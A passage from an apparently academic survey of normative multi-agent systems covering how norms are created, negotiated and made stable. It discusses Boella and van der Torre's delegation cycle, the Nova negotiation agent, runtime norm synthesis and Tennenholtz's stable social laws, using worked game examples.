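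A fairness constraint can decide between them. Suppose nobody in the household may do the same chore twice without someone else doing it in between. The second flatmate has to water on Monday, so the first must water on Thursday. Fairness can also depend on how far ahead the group plans. If a chore recurs every day and nobody may do it twice running, a two-day rota can satisfy the rule, but repeating a one-day rota would give the same person the chore every day.

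Alechina and colleagues prove that deciding whether any suitable division exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes easy if the order of the tasks is fixed and all agents make the same simple offer. Their method applies whatever fairness constraints the organisation supplies, but does not determine which constraints are fair.

In *Norm Creation in Proposition Control Games*, Sun and Robaldo rank norms by the payoffs they produce. A utilitarian norm maximises the sum of the agents' expected payoffs, an egalitarian norm maximises the payoff of the worst-off agent, and a Nash-product norm maximises the product of the payoffs. An opportunity-balanced norm averages the arrangements that would be best for each agent in turn.

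Their norms tell agents how to respond to random signals, as traffic lights do. In one game, two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge. If both give way, each gets 4. If only one gives way, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither does, both get 0. The utilitarian norm obliges a driver to give way on red and go on green. A device shows red to both drivers, only the first or only the second, with equal probability, and green to any driver not shown red. Each driver has an expected payoff of 10/3. A driver who sees red knows that the other is equally likely to have red or green, and expects 2.5 whether it obeys or not, so it gains nothing by breaking the norm. This works only if drivers cannot see each other's signals.

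Sun and Robaldo show that all four types can be computed in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the game grows. To get this result, they consider only norms that agents would follow without a sanction. In the prisoner's dilemma, no signal makes cooperation worthwhile, so their method can produce only the norm "defect".

Other researchers have built systems that generate norms while the agents are running. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports that the IRON system of Morales and colleagues produces norms that don't conflict, and is meant to avoid over-regulation by keeping only norms that are both effective and necessary. Riad and Golpayegani choose norms with a utility function that combines the objectives of the system and of its agents. Both approaches address costs that the four conditions leave out.

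### Violations that nobody punishes

The rule ¬x → V(n, a) makes recognition automatic. If a passenger has no ticket, the system recognises the violation and the fine necessarily follows. The model has no undetected offences, false accusations or lenient inspectors. Boella and van der Torre made this simplification to concentrate on how the agents interact.

In their work on contracts, they instead model the organisation as if it were an agent with desires and goals, which decides whether to treat an act as a violation and whether to punish it. An obligation to do x then has six parts. The organisation wants x done, wants to count failure to do x as a violation, and wants to punish violations. The agent under the obligation dislikes the sanction. The organisation would otherwise prefer to find no violations and to impose no sanctions. This reluctance matters because, if the organisation punished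 agents whether or not they obeyed, they would gain nothing by obeying.

An agent now has to predict the organisation's response before deciding what to do. In the example of the sale, the organisation cares more about punishing non-payment than about avoiding the trouble of doing so, so the buyer can expect a penalty. If the organisation had the opposite priorities, the buyer could keep the money. *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) uses this approach to model agents that break a norm because they believe they will escape the sanction.

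Some recent designs make enforcement part of the norm. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to turn a management goal into a norm with a trigger, an enforcement path and an appeal path. The prompt also lists what agents can observe and the evidence channels they have. Under the 2006 definition, an appeal would be pointless because the system recognises every violation and never finds one that did not occur.

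### Permissions and rules that define institutions

The agents in the cycle can create only norms that someone could violate, so they cannot create permissions. A robot permitted to enter the cold store violates nothing by staying out. If permission means only that no norm forbids the robot to enter, nobody needs to create it, and it disappears as soon as someone adds a prohibition. Boella and van der Torre suggest treating permissions as exceptions within a hierarchy of norms, but leave open which kind of permission the cycle should use.

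Constitutive rules are also missing. These have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and the philosopher John Searle used them to explain institutions such as money and marriage. In an example from the work on contracts, fencing a field counts as making it one's property. A rule against trespassing can then refer to property without mentioning fences. If the society later decides that inheriting a field also makes it one's property, the trespassing rule covers that field without being reworded.

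An obligation in the 2006 model resembles a constitutive rule, since failing to do task 1 counts as a violation. But the negotiators may propose only rules that lead to violations, sanctions or rewards. For example, they can oblige a robot to pay for using the cold store, but they cannot decide what counts as payment or who counts as the owner. The contract model includes rules that define such things and lets a contract create new ones, but the model has no joint goal from which to derive them.

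## Negotiating which norm to adopt

There are twelve ways to divide the five tasks among three agents, and the agents are unlikely to prefer the same one. Boella and van der Torre have them take turns making proposals. The agents use the same protocol to choose a joint goal and to choose a norm, and only the permitted proposals differ.

The agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent either proposes a deal or ends the negotiation without one. After a proposal, the other agents accept or reject it in order. A single rejection defeats the proposal, and the next agent in the order may then propose a deal. The negotiation succeeds once all the others accept. No agent may make the same proposal twice, but a different agent may propose it again.

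In the published example, each proposal divides the tasks and names a sanction for each agent. The sanctions stay the same throughout.

| Proposal | Agent 1's tasks | Agent 2's tasks | Agent 3's tasks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, by agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Agent 2 accepts, agent 3 rejects |
| Second, by agent 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | Agents 3 and 1 accept |

Agent 3 avoids task 3 by refusing. Agent 2 takes it on, although it had just accepted a deal in which it did only one task. The protocol allows this sequence of moves, called a history, but doesn't explain why agent 3 refused or why agent 2 conceded.

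### Reasoning backwards from the last offer

Boella and van der Torre explain such choices with backward induction. An agent works out what everyone would do at the last step, uses that to work out the step before, and so on back to the present. The last step comes after the negotiation, when each agent either fulfils its obligations or takes the sanction. An agent might therefore accept a norm it intends to break, and the others have to allow for this when they judge the deal.

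The example compares the history above with a rival one in which agent 3 makes the second proposal, keeping only task 5 and giving agent 2 tasks 2, 3 and 4. Agent 1 accepts the proposal, but agent 3 rejects it and agent 1 breaks off the negotiation. Agent 3 has to compare an agreement under which it does two tasks with no agreement at all. The printed example has some slips, since agent 3 proposes out of turn and then rejects its own proposal.

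For example, suppose the best state gives each agent a utility of 4, each task lowers the utility of the agent that does it by 1, and a failed negotiation gives everyone 0. Suppose also that the agents will keep to whatever they agree, and that they have time for only two proposals, the first by agent 1 and the second by agent 2.

If the first proposal fails, agents 1 and 3 will accept any division that agent 2 offers, because even an agent with three tasks gets 4 − 3 = 1. Agent 2 can therefore propose to do nothing, leaving tasks 1 and 2 to agent 1 and the rest to agent 3. Agent 1 can foresee that agent 2 will reject any first proposal that gives agent 2 work, so agent 2 ends up with no tasks whether the agents settle on the first proposal or the second.

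By these numbers, agent 2 made a mistake in the published history when it offered to do two tasks. The offer would make sense if agent 2 thought that agent 3 would refuse to do three tasks, or if it expected a worse deal in later rounds. The outcome also depends heavily on the order of turns. If agent 3 made the last proposal, it would do only task 5. The protocol takes the order as given, so it can favour one agent before the bargaining starts.

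Boella and van der Torre point out that backward induction requires a limit on the length of the histories, since otherwise there is no last step to start from. The ban on repeated proposals sets such a limit if the number of possible deals is finite. With twelve divisions and fixed sanctions, three agents can make at most 36 proposals, although that still allows an enormous number of histories.

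The other, more serious limit is that the agents' desires must be common knowledge. Everyone must know them, know that everyone else knows them, and so on. Agent 2 can safely leave three tasks to agent 3 only if it knows that agent 3 prefers this to failure. Agent 1, which moves first, needs to know what agent 2 believes about agent 3. Without common knowledge, each agent would need a model of the others' desires, of their models of one another's desires, and so on. Boella and van der Torre describe the efficient representation of these nested attitudes as an open problem.

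### When a rare ability helps

In the numerical example, being the only agent able to do a task is a disadvantage. Agent 2 could avoid all work because the other two could do everything between them. Agents 1 and 3 cannot, because only agent 1 can do task 1 and only agent 3 can do task 5.

It becomes an advantage if the others may go ahead without an agent that leaves, and that agent gets no share of the result. If agent 2 leaves, the other two can still finish all five tasks, so threatening to leave gives it little bargaining power. It would rather do three tasks and get 1 than be left out and get 0. If agent 1 leaves, the project fails. Agent 1 can therefore insist on doing only task 1, and agent 3 can likewise insist on doing only task 5. That leaves tasks 2, 3 and 4 to agent 2, which is the division agent 3 proposes in the rival history.

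*Negotiating the distribution of obligations with sanctions among autonomous agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2004) shows that being the only agent able to fulfil part of a group obligation is sometimes a drawback and sometimes a source of bargaining power. *Fair Distribution of Collective Obligations* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) describes a similar trade-off for agents that can perform more actions than others. Such an agent may be one of the few that can do a required action, but under some protocols it can also choose from a wider range of proposals. In the social delegation cycle, this imbalance arises only when the agents negotiate the norm, because Boella and van der Torre regard the choice of a joint goal as symmetric for all agents.

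Group obligations also give some agents a reason to prevent any agreement. Suppose a teacher tells a group of boys to tidy a room and threatens to keep all of them in if they don't. A boy who doesn't mind staying in may prefer that to tidying. The penalty for leaving the negotiation gives him a reason to agree. Boella and van der Torre let this penalty differ between agents, so older boys might face a harsher one than younger boys. A large enough penalty would also weaken the position of an indispensable agent, because walking out would be worse for it than doing an extra task.

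The cycle itself has no such penalty. Boella and colleagues leave it out of their 2008 protocol on the grounds that all the agents there have an interest in reaching agreement.

### Announcing goals and abilities

In the 2008 protocol, agents announce their abilities as well as their goals before they bargain. Its example involves the Sleeper, a monster in the online game EverQuest. Sony, the game's publisher, had intended the Sleeper to be unkillable, but about 170 to 180 players from three rival guilds killed it in a fight of roughly three hours. Boella and colleagues wanted to give players a way to organise this kind of cooperation, including norms the game's designers had not foreseen.

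The agents communicate through speech acts, which are utterances that also count as actions, such as promises. An agent that performs desire(a, φ) publicly commits itself to having the goal φ. The other players can press a "Me too!" button to make the same commitment. With desireall(a, φ), an agent declares that everyone has the goal, which commits each player who does not press "Not me!". Treating silence as consent saves hundreds of messages, but a player who isn't paying attention can acquire a public goal. Players can give each goal one of five priorities, from "essential" to "possible". They announce what they can do with power(a, φ), which has the same two buttons.

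These announcements show who depends on whom. Agent a depends on a group B for a goal if a wants the goal and cannot achieve it alone, B can achieve it, and no smaller group within B can. Anyone who knows the agents' powers and goals can work out these dependencies, but knowing the dependencies is not enough to work out the powers. For a large population, the system can show how many players have a power instead of naming them.

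In the example, agents a, b and c each negotiate for one type of player. Agent a first proposes a joint goal made up of stone-throwing and scaring the monster to death. Agent b rejects this and proposes adding a third part, showing the monster a picture, and everyone accepts. The agents then negotiate the norm:

| Part of the joint goal | Wanted by | Can be done by | Obligation falls on | Reason for accepting the norm for |
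|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the monster with stones | b, c | a, b | a | c |
| Show it a picture | a | b, c | b | a |
| Scare it to death | a, b | c | c | b |

The last column comes from a final speech act, accept-norm(a, n, g), in which agent a accepts norm n and names the announced goal g that the norm serves. Each of the three agents names a goal that another agent has to carry out. Agent c accepts because a will throw stones, a accepts because b will show the picture, and b accepts because c will scare the monster. If one of them fails to act, another loses its stated reason for accepting.

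Boella and colleagues say the agents agree on the larger joint goal because they know no other proposals remain. This doesn't follow from the protocol, which only stops an agent from repeating its own proposal, so c could have revived the one that a made first. To predict which joint goal the agents will adopt, one would still need to know how they weigh their goals and what they expect from further bargaining.

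### Conceding as time runs out

An agent that cannot reason through the whole negotiation needs another way to choose its next offer. In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) built a negotiating program that makes concessions as a deadline approaches. It works without information about its opponent's preferences, and its owner doesn't have to assign a payoff to every possible norm beforehand.

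A norm in Nova specifies who is subject to it, to whom they answer, when it applies and what it concerns. It can be a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation. Commitments resemble the obligations in the social delegation cycle. An authorisation is stronger than a mere permission, because whoever grants it violates the norm if the other party cannot use it. For example, a hospital that authorises an officer to read a patient's records must make sure the officer can read them.

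The program judges norms by values such as patient privacy and national security. Each agent gives its values weights that add up to 1, and has private knowledge of which facts promote or harm each value. To make a counteroffer, it revises the norm that its opponent last proposed. It can change the norm's parties, condition, action or type. The agent scores each change by adding the weights of the values that the change serves and subtracting the weights of those that it harms, and keeps only changes with a positive total.

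Suppose a hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security a weight of 0.3. Narrowing an authorisation from a whole government agency to one officer helps privacy and harms security, so the hospital scores the change at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For an agency with the opposite weights, the same change scores −0.4 and counts as a concession.

The program applies one change after another to the opponent's offer, building a graph that leads from that offer to the norms the program ranks highest. A norm's score is the highest total along any path that reaches it. The program starts with offers at the far end of the graph and moves back towards the opponent's position as time runs out. Among the highest-scoring offers at a given distance, it picks the one most similar to the opponent's latest offer. It accepts any offer that scores at least as well as the one it was about to make.

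In a sample negotiation, the government agency first asks for unconditional access to patient records for the whole agency. The hospital responds by proposing a prohibition. The agency then proposes authorising access only in national security cases, and the hospital further limits this to a single officer. Neither side had its final offer in mind at the start.

Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova on 16 computer science students. Each student played the agency in two negotiations, each limited to five minutes. Nova played the hospital in one, and a simpler program that conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left played it in the other. Seven students had the hard assignment of winning access without conditions. The other nine had an easier one and could settle for access by one officer in a national security case.

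| Average result | Hard: Nova | Hard: simpler program | Easier: Nova | Easier: simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score of the two sides (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Number of rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Student's rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Collaboration (7-point scale) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| Transparency (7-point scale) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

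In the hard assignment, none of the differences was statistically significant. In the easier one, Aydoğan and colleagues report significant differences in the three scores the students gave, but not in the joint score or the number of rounds. The differences in joint score were large, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09, so a bigger sample might have shown whether they were real.

They conclude that Nova reaches better agreements, but the joint scores suggest that its advantage is reaching agreement more often. Three students in each group failed to reach any agreement with the simpler program. If those failures count as 0, the simpler program's successful negotiations had an average joint score of about 0.5 in both groups, the same as Nova's overall average. The instructions also told every student to negotiate with Nova first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

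Nova's slow concessions can also be a disadvantage. If the opponent's first offer is very bad for the agent, the graph is larger and the agent concedes more slowly. Aydoğan and colleagues expect this to make it seem less collaborative. The experiment covered only two parties negotiating a single norm. The program does not negotiate sanctions, so the two sides can agree on a norm that one of them would gain by breaking.

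### Writing norms while the system runs

All these procedures assume that the agents already know they need a norm. In runtime norm synthesis, a program monitors the system for conflicts and writes norms to prevent them. Some methods identify what an agent did just before a conflict and prohibit that action. If two warehouse robots collide at a crossing, for example, the new norm might forbid a robot to enter while another is approaching from its left. Riad and Golpayegani (2021), in *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, tested their method on a similar problem with two intersecting roads and report that it could pursue several objectives at once while adopting new norms.

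Finding a suitable norm can be hard even with good records of past behaviour. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that writing or revising a norm to classify every recorded run of a system correctly is NP-complete. It suggests seeking approximate norms, which would misclassify some runs.

Most runtime methods rely on a central program that can observe the whole system, and the agents subject to the norms have no say. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, propose letting these agents start the process. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for governing shared resources, including that the people affected by rules should help make them and that rules should suit local conditions.

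In their framework, an agent can request a change to the current norms when obeying them may lead to conflict, when it repeatedly finds it rational to break one, when it sees a way to improve matters, or when a prohibition gets in the way of its goals. In the request, the agent explains the situation and the reason for the change, and includes a draft norm if it can write one.

The request goes to a "synthesizer", an agent responsible for some of the ordinary agents. It can observe their actions and knows the system's goals, actions and norms. The synthesizers draft a norm, discuss it and vote on it. If they agree, an "Oracle" must then approve the norm before it takes effect. Morris-Martin and colleagues don't expect ordinary agents to write norms properly, because they don't know enough about the system and its history. Requiring agents to write norms could also exclude simpler ones.

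This arrangement gives ordinary agents less power than the social delegation cycle, where any negotiator can reject a proposal. Here an agent can request a norm but cannot veto one that another agent requested, which also means that a single agent cannot block a change that everyone else needs. The Oracle provides a check on the synthesizers, but since every change needs its approval, it could be as vulnerable to attack or fraud as a lone legislator.

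*Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the proposal, puts part of it into practice. It uses a symbolic learning system called XHAIL to revise a set of norms written in InstAL, a language for specifying institutions. A case study based on Marek Sergot's room scenario shows how the revisions could resolve conflicts that arose while the system was running. This shows that the method is feasible, but not how well it would cope with many agents making competing requests.

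Morris-Martin and colleagues also criticise norm synthesis researchers for stopping once they have found a suitable set of norms and assuming either that the agents will adopt them or that the system will make violations impossible. In their own framework, adoption is a separate stage, and each agent can still reject a norm after the synthesizers and the Oracle have approved it.

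## When a social law is stable

Agents that have agreed on a norm may still do better by breaking it. To work out when this would be true without sanctions, Tennenholtz compares the payoff an agent can guarantee itself by obeying a social law with what it could guarantee itself by deviating.

### Useful, quasi-stable and stable laws

In the game ⟨N, S, T, U₁, U₂⟩, a social law leaves agent 1 a permitted subset S₀ of S and agent 2 a permitted subset T₀ of T. Each agent judges a strategy by its worst outcome. If agent 2 obeys the law, strategy s guarantees agent 1 the payoff

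U₁(s, T₀) = the minimum of U₁(s, t) over all t in T₀.

Agent 2 works out U₂(S₀, t) in the same way. When the other agent may take any action, the best payoff an agent can guarantee itself is its maximin value. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 2 for each agent, because defecting always yields at least 2, while cooperating may yield only 1.

With q as the efficiency parameter, Tennenholtz's definitions are:

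- A law is **useful** if each agent has a permitted strategy that guarantees it at least q. That is, U₁(s, T₀) ≥ q for some s in S₀, and U₂(S₀, t) ≥ q for some t in T₀.
- A useful law is **quasi-stable** if no forbidden strategy guarantees more than the best permitted one. No s′ outside S₀ has U₁(s′, T₀) > max U₁(s, T₀), where s ranges over S₀, and the same holds for agent 2.
- A quasi-stable law is **stable** if each agent's payoff is the same for every pair of permitted strategies.

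In the prisoner's dilemma with q = 3, the law "cooperate" is useful but not quasi-stable, since defecting against an obedient partner guarantees 4. It is also the only useful law at that level, so without a sanction, no quasi-stable law gives the agents 3 each.

A convention permits each agent only one strategy, say s for agent 1 and t for agent 2. Since t is the only permitted reply, the guaranteed payoff to agent 1 of any strategy s′ is U₁(s′, t). Quasi-stability therefore means that s is a best reply to t and t is a best reply to s, which is the definition of a pure Nash equilibrium. Usefulness also requires both payoffs to be at least the efficiency parameter q, so a quasi-stable convention is exactly a pure Nash equilibrium that meets this threshold. It is also stable, because it permits only one pair of strategies.

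### A stable law where no convention is stable

Tennenholtz proves that a law can be more stable if it permits more than one strategy. This extra freedom is not needed to guarantee a payoff, because if a law guarantees both agents q, so does a convention that tells each agent to use the strategy that guarantees it q. The proof uses a four-strategy game of the following kind. Agent 1 chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

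| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let q = 1. Only the four pairs made up of A and B give both agents a payoff of at least 1, so a useful convention has to be one of these. None of them is an equilibrium, because agent 2 gains by switching to D if agent 1 has to play A, and to C if agent 1 has to play B.

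Under the law "use only A or B", agent 2 would still get 2 by playing D against A, but would get 0 by playing D against B. Playing C would give it 2 against B and 0 against A. Agent 1 may play either A or B, so C and D each guarantee agent 2 nothing, whereas A and B each guarantee 1. The same reasoning keeps agent 1 from playing C or D. Every permitted pair gives a payoff of 1 to each agent, so the law is stable. A convention would remove either A, which deters C, or B, which deters D.

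Tennenholtz gives the example of two investors with four options, A to D. If the law requires one investor to put its money in a particular place, the other can exploit this. If the law only rules out C and D, neither can be sure where the other's money is.

Tennenholtz assumes that an agent's choice depends on circumstances that can change over time and that the designer and the other agents may not know. The law depends on this uncertainty, because if agent 1 always played A out of habit, agent 2 could learn to play D.

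Tennenholtz distinguishes the law from an instruction to randomise between A and B, as in a mixed-strategy equilibrium, where agents choose at random with fixed probabilities. This is partly because an outside observer can see that an agent has played C but usually cannot see whether it tossed a coin. Tennenholtz wondered whether the strategies permitted by a stable law are also those used in some mixed equilibrium, but could neither prove nor disprove it. With payoffs taken at face value, this is not true in general. If each 2 in the table is replaced with a 3, the law remains stable, because C and D still guarantee only 0. But however agent 2 divides its play between A and B, it plays one of them at least half the time, so one of C and D gives agent 1 an average payoff of at least 1.5. Obeying gives agent 1 only 1, so no equilibrium mixes just A and B.

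### Games with no stable law

Some games have no stable law, whatever the efficiency parameter. In this one, agent 1 wants to match agent 2's choice and agent 2 wants to avoid a match:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 2, 4 | 3, 2 |

No two pairs of strategies give an agent the same payoff, so a law that permits more than one pair cannot be stable. The remaining laws are conventions, which permit only one pair, and none of the four is an equilibrium, because agent 2 would gain by switching after a match and agent 1 would gain by switching after a mismatch.

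The game does have quasi-stable laws, and one of them shows why Tennenholtz wanted the stronger condition. Let q = 2, and suppose the law leaves agent 1 free and tells agent 2 to play B. Agent 1 can guarantee itself 3 by playing B. Agent 2 gets at least 2 from B but risks getting 1 from A, if agent 1 also plays A. So neither agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by deviating. Agent 2 obeys only because agent 1 might play A. But agent 1 has no reason to play A, because when agent 2 obeys, agent 1 gets 1 from A and 3 from B. If agent 2 knows agent 1's payoffs, it can work this out, switch to A and get 4. Stability excludes such cases because under a stable law an agent is equally well off with any of its permitted strategies, so it might use any of them.

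### Finding a stable law

Searching for a stable convention is easy. If each agent has n strategies, there are n² pairs of strategies, and a program can check each pair against the alternatives in its row and column. But a law is a pair of subsets of strategies, one for each agent, and an agent with 20 strategies has more than a million subsets. Tennenholtz proves that finding a stable law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete.

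The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a game. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the problem is to find truth values for the variables that make every clause true. Three variables can take eight combinations of values, and seven of these make a given clause true. Each agent in the game has seven strategies per clause, one for each of these combinations, plus one extra strategy dᵢ for each clause i. The efficiency parameter is 0, and the payoffs work as follows:

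- If both agents play combinations that agree on any shared variables, each gets 0. If the combinations contradict each other, both get a negative payoff.
- An agent that plays dᵢ gets a positive payoff against a combination for any other clause, but a negative one against a combination for clause i. The other agent gets the opposite.
- If both play one of the extra strategies, both get a negative payoff.

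A stable law cannot permit any dᵢ, because somebody would then risk a negative payoff. It must permit at least one combination for each clause, or the missing clause's dᵢ would be a safe and profitable deviation. The permitted combinations also must not contradict one another, so together they give truth values that satisfy the whole formula. Conversely, any truth values that satisfy the formula give a stable law. The difficulty comes from the same feature that made "use only A or B" work. The law has to permit enough strategies to block every deviation, but not so many that they conflict.

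The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if agent 2 has n strategies and agent 1 has only about log n, because an algorithm can then try every subset of agent 1's strategies. If n is 1,024 and agent 1 has 10 strategies, there are 1,023 nonempty subsets. For each subset, the algorithm collects agent 2's best strategies that guarantee at least q and then checks whether either agent could gain by deviating.

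Tennenholtz also describes stable laws as patterns in graphs. This version covers symmetric games, where swapping the agents' roles swaps their payoffs, and laws that treat both agents alike and guarantee exactly q. Draw an arrow from strategy s to strategy r in graph G₁ if s pays at least q against r, in G₂ if it pays exactly q, and in G₃ if it pays less than q. A set of permitted strategies forms a stable law if it meets three conditions:

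1. In G₁, every permitted strategy has an arrow to every permitted strategy, itself included (the set is a "clique").
2. In G₂, every permitted strategy has an arrow to at least one permitted strategy.
3. In G₃, every forbidden strategy has an arrow to at least one permitted strategy (the set is "dominating").

Tennenholtz states this as an equivalence, but it doesn't quite match the definitions. Condition 3 requires each deviation to risk a payoff below q, but the definition of quasi-stability also allows a deviation that guarantees exactly q, so a stable law can fail the test. Condition 2 only ensures that all permitted strategies have the same guaranteed payoff. This matches Tennenholtz's definition in words but is weaker than the formula, which makes every payoff equal.

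The graphs are most useful for games in which both agents get 0 if they choose the same strategy, and one agent's gain is always the other's loss. One graph is enough for such a game, with an arrow from strategy s to strategy r if s loses to r. If some strategy never loses, both agents can adopt it as a convention. Otherwise, a stable law exists if one can colour the strategies red and blue so that no arrow joins two of the same colour. The law then permits only the blue strategies, and every red strategy loses to at least one of them.

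Rock-paper-scissors has neither property, since its three arrows form a triangle, and it has no stable law. In a version with four options in a circle, each option loses to the next and ties with the one opposite. A law that permits only two opposite options is stable, because they tie with each other and each forbidden option beats one of them and loses to the other.

### Are maximin agents too cautious?

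All these results assume that agents care only about the worst case. If the 2s in the four-strategy game were 1,000s, the law "use only A or B" would still count as stable, although an agent that obeyed it would give up a fair chance of 1,000 to protect a payoff of 1. An agent that maximised its expected payoff, as most of economics assumes agents do, would usually break the law.

Tennenholtz has two replies. One is that many artificial agents work under contract. A robot's programmer may promise a client that the robot will attain k of n possible goals, and the payment depends on what the programmer can guarantee. The payoff is then the number of goals attained, and a deviation that might attain fewer than promised is a bad idea even if it attains more on average. Tennenholtz thinks the same holds for competing software houses and for automated guided vehicles in factories.

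The other reply is that payoffs are utilities, which in decision theory are numbers that a theorist ascribes to an agent based on its choices. Leonard Savage gave conditions under which an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and Ronen Brafman and Tennenholtz later did the same for maximin. So critics cannot fix the utilities first and then object that maximin handles them badly.

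The reply about contracts is convincing when someone has promised a particular result, but it does not cover a trading program whose owner wants a good average return. The reply about utilities shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but not that any given agent chooses that way. One practical advantage of maximin is that agents need to know only their own payoffs, not how likely others are to take each action.

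Tennenholtz also extends the theory to less cautious agents. An agent's regret is the difference between the payoff it got and the best it could have got, given what the other agent did. A minimax-regret agent picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the four-strategy game under "use only A or B", an agent that plays A or B gets 1 when the best reply would have given it 2, so its regret is 1. If it plays C or D, it may get 0 when it could have had 2, so its largest regret is 2, and it therefore obeys the law. Under a convention, it would know the other agent's choice and could deviate with no regret. The result is similar for agents that consider the ratio of the two payoffs instead of the difference, and the complexity theorems also carry over.

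This extension does not resolve the objection about average returns. If the 2s become 1,000s, obeying brings a regret of 999 and deviating a possible regret of 1,000, so the minimax-regret agent still obeys. The law is stable for several kinds of agent that avoid probabilities, but not for one that estimates how often the other agent plays A.

### Minimal, simple and conservative laws

A game may have many useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggest preferring a minimal one, which forbids no more than it has to. They replace payoffs with two kinds of goal. An agent must be able to achieve its liveness goals, such as reaching a particular station, while safety goals, such as avoiding collisions, must hold at all times. A useful law ensures safety and leaves each agent a permitted way to achieve each of its liveness goals, whatever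 the others do within the law. It is minimal if no other useful law forbids only some of the strategies it forbids.

In one example, robots move between stations on a ring. At each step, a robot can move one station clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay put, and it can see whether the two stations on either side are occupied. One law requires every robot to move clockwise at every step. The robots never collide, and each can reach any station within one lap, but they have no choice about what to do.

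A less restrictive law would also work. It could let a robot stay put if the station behind it is empty, because no other robot could then run into it. It could also let a robot move back one station if the two stations behind it are empty. A robot could still always move clockwise, and so reach its goal. The law that requires constant movement is therefore not minimal. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz value the flexibility of a less restrictive law because a robot's goals or surroundings may change after the designer has written the law.

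A more flexible law can require more capable agents, however. A robot needs no sensors to keep moving clockwise, but it has to look behind itself to follow the more permissive law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore treat simplicity, meaning how little a law requires of the agents' abilities, as a separate criterion. A system may also have several minimal laws. Finding one can be hard, since Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that the general problem of relaxing a law by removing constraints is NP-hard.

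Choosing a minimal law sometimes favours a stable one. In the four-strategy game, the convention "both play A" forbids more than is necessary to guarantee each agent a payoff of 1. The law "use only A or B" is minimal, because if agent 1 could also play C, agent 2 would have no permitted strategy that guarantees 1. But a minimal law can also be unstable, as "cooperate" is in the prisoner's dilemma with q = 3.

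In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue that a society will accept a law more readily if it changes how agents already behave as little as possible. They model a system as a set of states with transitions between them, and a law as a list of forbidden transitions. The designer wants a law that achieves some objective while keeping the new system close to the old one.

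The choice of law depends on how one measures closeness. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to teachers. The director may keep it or hand it back, and the objective is to leave the director no choice. The designer could order the director either to hand it back or to keep it. Each order removes one transition, so a measure that counts removals does not distinguish the two. But if the director has to keep the laptop, nobody else can ever use it. They therefore also consider ranked lists of properties worth preserving, and measure a law by the most important property it destroys. If the top property is that the laptop can always come back, the designer will order the director to return it.

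This measure does not count how many properties a law destroys, so it rates a law that destroys every minor property as better than one that destroys a single major property. The premise that agents accept smaller changes more readily comes from an analogy with human societies, and Ågotnes and colleagues offer no experiment to support it.

### Laws with conditions

Real laws usually forbid an action only in certain circumstances. Recent work expresses these circumstances in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for stating what groups of agents can bring about over time. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in C can ensure φ whatever everyone else does, where φ may concern the next moment, all future moments or some later moment.

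*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) allows any such formula as the condition for an action. For example, a law could say that robot 1 may enter a crossing only if robots 2 and 3 can still ensure that they reach their chargers. Designers can also combine laws, for instance by permitting only what two laws both permit. If a law would leave an agent with no permitted action in some state, that agent may take any action there.

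In the 1990s, Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete when conditions describe only the current state. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that the problem remains NP-complete when conditions describe what agents can achieve. Their main step is to show that if a suitable law exists, there is also a fairly short one, which a program can check quickly.

In *Changing the Rules of the Game*, Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2025) study small repairs to existing rules. For instance, a university may prefer to adjust a selection procedure that seems unfair rather than replace it. Their logic, LAMB, describes a repair as a series of steps, each of which changes a fact about a state, redirects a transition or adds a state. A program can check in polynomial time whether a given series achieves the designer's goal. Deciding whether any series up to a given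 length achieves it is NP-complete, and the paper leaves algorithms for constructing one to future work.

### Laws when actions can fail

Most of this theory assumes that actions have predictable effects. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose actions may go wrong and who maximise their expected reward. Planning around everyone else takes a lot of computation, so each agent plans as if the others were doing nothing, and the law is supposed to make that assumption safe.

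Let Eᵢ be the reward that agent i expects if it plans as though it were alone. A system is α-robust if each agent gets at least α·Eᵢ when all of them carry out their solo plans. With α = 0.8, for example, an agent that expects 10 gets at least 8. To find the highest α, the method first computes which moves are optimal for each agent alone. It then finds the combination of these moves that is worst for each agent. The highest α is the lowest ratio of worst-case to expected reward across the agents.

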